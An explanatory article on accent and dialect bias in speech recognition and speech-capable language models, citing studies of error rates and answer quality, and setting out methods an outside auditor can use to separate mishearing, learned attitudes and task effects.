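The word error rate of transcription software is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

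The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar don't explain it. Koenecke and colleagues traced it to the part of the software that interprets sound, and suspected that the training data, which they could not inspect, had too few recordings of Black speakers. The white speakers were all from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents may have contributed. All five products have changed since the study.

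Newer speech models answer spoken questions directly, so they can treat speakers unequally even when they recognize every word. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) describes a test in which voice-cloning software read the same words in six English accents, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. LFM2-Audio's average ratings were 0.59 points lower for an Eastern European accent than for a southern British one. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest difference between accents was 0.14 points. The answers were about equally polite (88% of direct comparisons for respect were ties), so their tone would give users little reason to suspect that they were getting less helpful answers.

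The result depends partly on the method of comparison. When the rating model had to pick the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. This comparison used only 238 groups, so it could have missed small differences.

### Mishearing, attitudes or the task

A model may give a less helpful answer because it was trained on too few recordings of the speaker's accent and misheard the question. An auditor can check this by having the model transcribe the same recordings and comparing answers only where the transcript is perfect. Suppose the answers average 7.0 out of ten for one accent and 6.2 for another reading the same script. If the averages on perfectly transcribed recordings are 7.0 and 6.6, mishearing probably explains about half of the gap. The estimate is rough because the perfectly transcribed recordings may also be those with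 the lightest accents.

Any remaining gap could reflect attitudes that the model learned from its training text. Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that language models associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. Poor hearing can't explain this, because the dialects were in writing. More text in a dialect would not necessarily help either. Much of what a model reads about a group may come from people outside it, and Deas and colleagues judged that over a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 might be unsuitable for a model to imitate. (Their annotators rarely agreed on which ones, so that share is uncertain.)

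The effect of accent also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) compares the answers that speech models give to people with different accents across five tasks. In a check with 24 speakers, accent made the most difference when the models gave advice, with an average score of 8.25 on VIBE's measure of bias, and the least when they reviewed job candidates, with 1.97. The models and speakers were the same in every task, so a shortage of recordings can't fully explain the results. The low score for reviewing candidates is also surprising, since one might expect prejudice to show most there.

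When a model scores people's speech, its instructions can also create a gap. If it is told to score fluency or pronunciation, it may give an unfamiliar accent a lower score because it is following those instructions. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with instructions to score only the content of the answer. The three causes can also act together, and nobody can tell exactly how much each contributes to a gap without retraining the model on different recordings, as in the share-variation test.

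### What an outside auditor can still do

In the easiest test, an auditor sends the model matched prompts that differ only in dialect or accent, repeats each one several times because answers vary by chance, and compares the results. A consistent difference shows that the dialect or accent changed the answer, but not whether missing data was the reason. Matching also removes some real differences between speakers. People who speak a dialect may ask about different things or phrase their requests differently, and a cloned voice reading a standard script won't capture that.

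For whole languages, the auditor can use a parallel test set, which asks the same questions in each. Besides making the comparison fairer, this makes it more precise. Suppose a model answers 840 of 1,000 questions correctly in English and 780 in Tamil, a gap of 6 percentage points. With different questions in each language, the margin of error on the gap would be about 3.4 points. With the same questions, only those it got right in one language and wrong in the other affect the gap. If there were 100 right only in English and 40 right only in Tamil, the margin would be

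1.96 × √(100 + 40 − 60²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 2.3 points

A low score may still result from errors in translating the test. Jeha and colleagues, for instance, used software to translate their science questions into Arabic. Translated questions also tend to cover what matters to speakers of the original language, so a model could do well on them while knowing little about life in Tamil Nadu, for example. Al Ghussin and colleagues catalogued 277 tests of cultural knowledge by language, region and topic. Their catalogue can help an auditor find questions written for the group being assessed.

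Searching an open collection can suggest where a model's behaviour came from. Dodge and colleagues asked a model trained partly on C4 to choose between ethnic groups in questions such as which of two women was a bad driver. It favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arab people. They then searched C4 for paragraphs mentioning either group and found that, among words with a positive or negative tone, 73.2% were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". This difference fits the model's answers, but Dodge and colleagues note that they did not show that it caused them.

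Searching C4 gives even weaker evidence about a model whose developer keeps the training data secret. The developer probably used many of the same web pages, but may have filtered them differently and added books, licensed archives or users' conversations. A dialect missing from C4 could be present in the secret data, or the developer could have removed even more of it.
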